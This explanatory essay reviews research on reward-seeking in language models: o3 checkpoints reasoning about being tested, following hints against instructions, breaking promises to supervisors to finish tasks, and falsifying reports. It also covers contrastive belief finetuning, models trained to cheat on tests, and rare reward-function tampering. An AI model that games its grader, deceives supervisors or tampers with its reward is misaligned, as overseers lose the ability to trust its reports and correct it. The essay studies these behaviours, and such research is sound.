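In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) compare this with a game-playing agent that had always found a coin at the right-hand end of a level. The agent seemed to be seeking the coin, but it had learned to run right, and moving the coin would show this. To show that a model is seeking approval, an experimenter has to make it believe that the grader wants one thing and the user or developer wants another.

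The researchers call a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The grader may be used in training or in a test, or it may be a monitor that watches the model after release. A model that has only learned a trick that scores well is not reward-seeking in this sense.

### What models write about their graders

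Language models often reason in text before they answer, so the obvious way to learn what they believe is rewarded is to read that reasoning. In March 2026 OpenAI reported how this reasoning changed while it was training o3 to solve harder problems, before any safety training. On tests designed to reveal misbehaviour, the share of answers in which the model said it might be taking such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Reasoning about scoring and oversight in general also became more common on tests of ability. In one test such reasoning increased while the total length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so the model was not simply writing more.

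It is hard to infer a motive from this. In one test, the model answered a survey that could reveal a wish for power, then had to give a safety board a copy of its answers. Over training, it reasoned more about oversight and reward, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. In another test, about falsified records, safety training cut such reasoning from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of answers and misbehaviour from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had become honest for good reasons or had stopped writing these thoughts down. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* questions whether the transcripts OpenAI published show what OpenAI says they show.

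Researchers can also study a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of this activity in Claude Opus 4.8 detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. Anthropic also suppressed internal representations of a grader in a later model, according to passages quoted in the online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Some rewarded behaviours then became less common, so the representations did affect the model's behaviour. But the behaviours that declined were mostly habits of style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misbehaviour.

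A simpler test gives the model an instruction and a hint that a different answer would score better. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a late checkpoint of o3 (a copy saved late in training) followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released model. Even when told that people would review every such case, it sometimes reasoned that this was a bluff and followed the hint anyway.

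The July researchers also stated in the prompt what the grader and another party each preferred. The o3 checkpoints mostly followed the grader's preference, but this tendency did not consistently grow over training. When the conflict appeared in the user's message, a later model, GPT-5.5, favoured the grader by 19 or 40 percentage points, depending on the other party. Adding one line to the prompt turned this into a slight preference against the grader.

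The researchers think capable models recognise an open conflict as a test and respond to what they think the tester wants. This is plausible, and GPT-5.5 sometimes wrote that it was doing this. But the researchers rejected the open-conflict method partly because it did not produce the trend they expected, so their preferred method needs checks that don't depend on that trend.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

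That method, contrastive synthetic document finetuning, starts with choices of coding style that don't affect whether a program works, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks.

The researchers had a language model write about 4,600 documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards double quotes, and another 4,600 in which OpenAI's leadership wants single quotes. The documents looked like news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The researchers trained one copy of the model under study on both sets, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave both copies the same programming tasks, without mentioning anyone's preferences, and counted how often each copy used double quotes. The measure is

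grader gap = rate of double quotes when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers single quotes

The rates below are invented.

| What decides the model's style | Grader prefers double, leadership single | Grader prefers single, leadership double | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader's preference | 90% | 10% | +80 points |
| The leadership's preference | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
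| A fixed habit of using double quotes | 90% | 90% | 0 |

Both copies read about both styles, so a difference between them cannot arise just because reading about double quotes makes a model use them. The documents never described a model adopting either style, so the copies had no example to imitate.

The second party addresses a problem in early trials, which gave the model only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that a European law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns only what the grader rewards may assume that users want the same thing.

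### Models with known targets

To check the measure, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. One learned to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each version's gaps favoured the party it had learned to please. For example, when choosing between two ways of building a list, the grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over users by 81 points.

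On three other sets of tasks, however, the user-pleasing version leaned slightly towards the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* attributes this to the model rather than the measure. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and training moved it towards users on all four sets. The researchers also consider this version the least well trained, because it named users as its priority in 82 per cent of answers, while the other two named their own targets in 94 and 99 per cent.

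But when the researchers tested the three versions' behaviour before giving them any documents, the user-pleasing one sided with its target 72 per cent of the time, and the others sided with theirs 67 and 70 per cent of the time. The gap is therefore safer for comparing versions of one model than for deciding which party a single model favours most.

The researchers made such a comparison using two models they had no part in training. Redwood Research had rewarded both for passing programming tests, which taught them to cheat. On the list-building choice, averaged over three opposing parties, gpt-oss-120b's gap in the grader's favour was 33 points without this training and 86 with it. Kimi K2.5's gap rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood Research had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had internalised the training more than Kimi K2.5 had.

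The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned. A habit of cheating in one particular way would not explain why the models changed how they build lists, so the training seems to have taught them something more general about satisfying graders.

### Broken promises

The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, all from before safety training, and averaged the results over three style choices and 14 sets of tasks. Because a rate near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move, they compared log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the rate. On this scale, a rise from 50 to 55 per cent is 0.20 and a rise from 90 to 95 per cent is 0.75.

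The gap in the grader's favour grew over training, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Gaps in pairs without the grader changed much less. The trend also appeared in plain percentages, but it was uneven. On one set of tasks involving ethical dilemmas, the grader's lead over users probably shrank.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model needed a tool to finish a programming task, but to get access it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

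| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report, gave a similar pattern.

The documents did not cause the 87 per cent rate of dishonesty, since the late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read them. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, but changed little when it learned that the leadership demands honesty while the grader rewards finishing the task.

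At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents had reduced promise-breaking to well below its original level. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty simply made honesty more salient. The difference between the two copies is therefore better evidence than the change in either one.

These checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that people used. Safety training might have made the model care more about what its developers want, or it might only have changed the model's beliefs about what graders reward. The 33-point gap in the original gpt-oss-120b shows that the tendency also occurs in a finished model.

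### Other explanations for the trend

A later checkpoint might just be better at recalling the documents. It did mention them more often in its reasoning, even when the researchers compared answers of similar length. The trend remained when they kept only the answers that recalled the preferences correctly, but this left very few answers from the early checkpoint.

When the o3 checkpoints did mention the documents, they nearly always mentioned the grader and rarely the other parties. A reward-seeker might well do this, but so might a model that associates code more closely with graders than with company executives. The researchers suggest testing the grader against the programming language's official style guide, which is at least as closely tied to code, but they had not yet done so.

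Each rate also comes from a single trained copy. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, using an earlier version of the method, the results differed by no more than 6 points, which is small compared with a gap of 78. However, the five copies were trained on mostly the same documents. A larger uncertainty is that the whole trend comes from one training run of one model, mostly on short programming tasks. The researchers limit their claims about reward-seeking to the tasks they tested, since a model may think about graders when it writes code but not when it chats.

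In the discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one of the researchers expects that more capable models may recognize that the documents are false, so the method may not keep working. A search of about 80,000 answers found only one that suggested the information might be a false lead, but the search could not detect unstated doubts.

### How this differs from devaluing a food

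Like outcome devaluation, the method changes something separately from the action, then tests whether the action changes too. Both copies read about the same styles and the same parties, which parallels the rat experiments that paired each action equally often with both foods. A fixed S-R connection between a programming task and a style cannot explain why the copies differ.

But devaluation changes how much the rat wants the food, which in MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms is the value of an outcome. The documents change an expectancy, the model's belief about what will earn approval, and leave the value of approval unchanged. The closest equivalent for a rat would be to teach it, away from the levers, that sucrose now comes from the other lever.

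The experiments also differ in method. A rat learns that it dislikes a food by tasting it, whereas the researchers changed the model's belief by training its weights further, which might have altered more than that belief. They did not compare the models before and after this training on a wide range of unrelated tasks.

An S-R theorist could still explain the results by arguing that training may have connected the thought "the grader prefers this" directly to the preferred action, much as Hull connected the sensations from r_G to a turn in the maze. Such a model would follow the grader without wanting approval, just as a cue for sucrose can make a rat press a lever for sucrose it no longer likes. To test this, researchers would have to devalue approval, perhaps by training the model to believe that nobody will use the score. If the model kept following the grader, its compliance would look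 like a habit.

The results also do not show why a model would want approval, because both the fitness-seekers and the schemers that Mallen and Shlegeris describe would follow the grader.

In the discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, one participant argued that a model with a hidden long-term aim would not follow such an obvious hint, because doing so would reveal the aim. Another replied that a model without safety training has little reason to expect bad consequences from doing so. The model also reasons at such length about what the testers really want that even the honest test Redwood Research proposes might not reveal its motive.

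### Following the grader and tampering with it

In the Anthropic experiment that Turner relies on, which Carson Denison and colleagues published in 2024, Claude altered its reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials, although the function was obviously broken. The July paper cites the same study in warning that a reward-seeker might eventually try to seize the reward process. The eight cases show that a model can alter its reward function, but the low rate seems to be much better evidence for Turner's view.

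The two studies measured different things, so their results are compatible. The July results do not meet the conditions Turner set for being proved wrong, because a model that breaks its promise to use the tool still finishes the task, and a program works with either kind of quotation mark. The test with the hint comes closer to meeting them, because following the hint meant disobeying the instruction. But Turner asks for varied tasks, and the model did nothing to change how it was scored.

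Højmark and colleagues have evidence that beliefs about the grader influenced what these models did, that this influence grew during a real training run, and that it could outweigh the developer's stated wish for honesty. Reading the models' reasoning could not have established this much. They have not shown that any of the models wanted the reward signal itself.

Turner can claim that tampering was very rare even when researchers encouraged it, though he accepts that the study tested only for tampering. Doing what the grader rewards is usually easier than changing the grader, so a model that wanted approval might never need to tamper.
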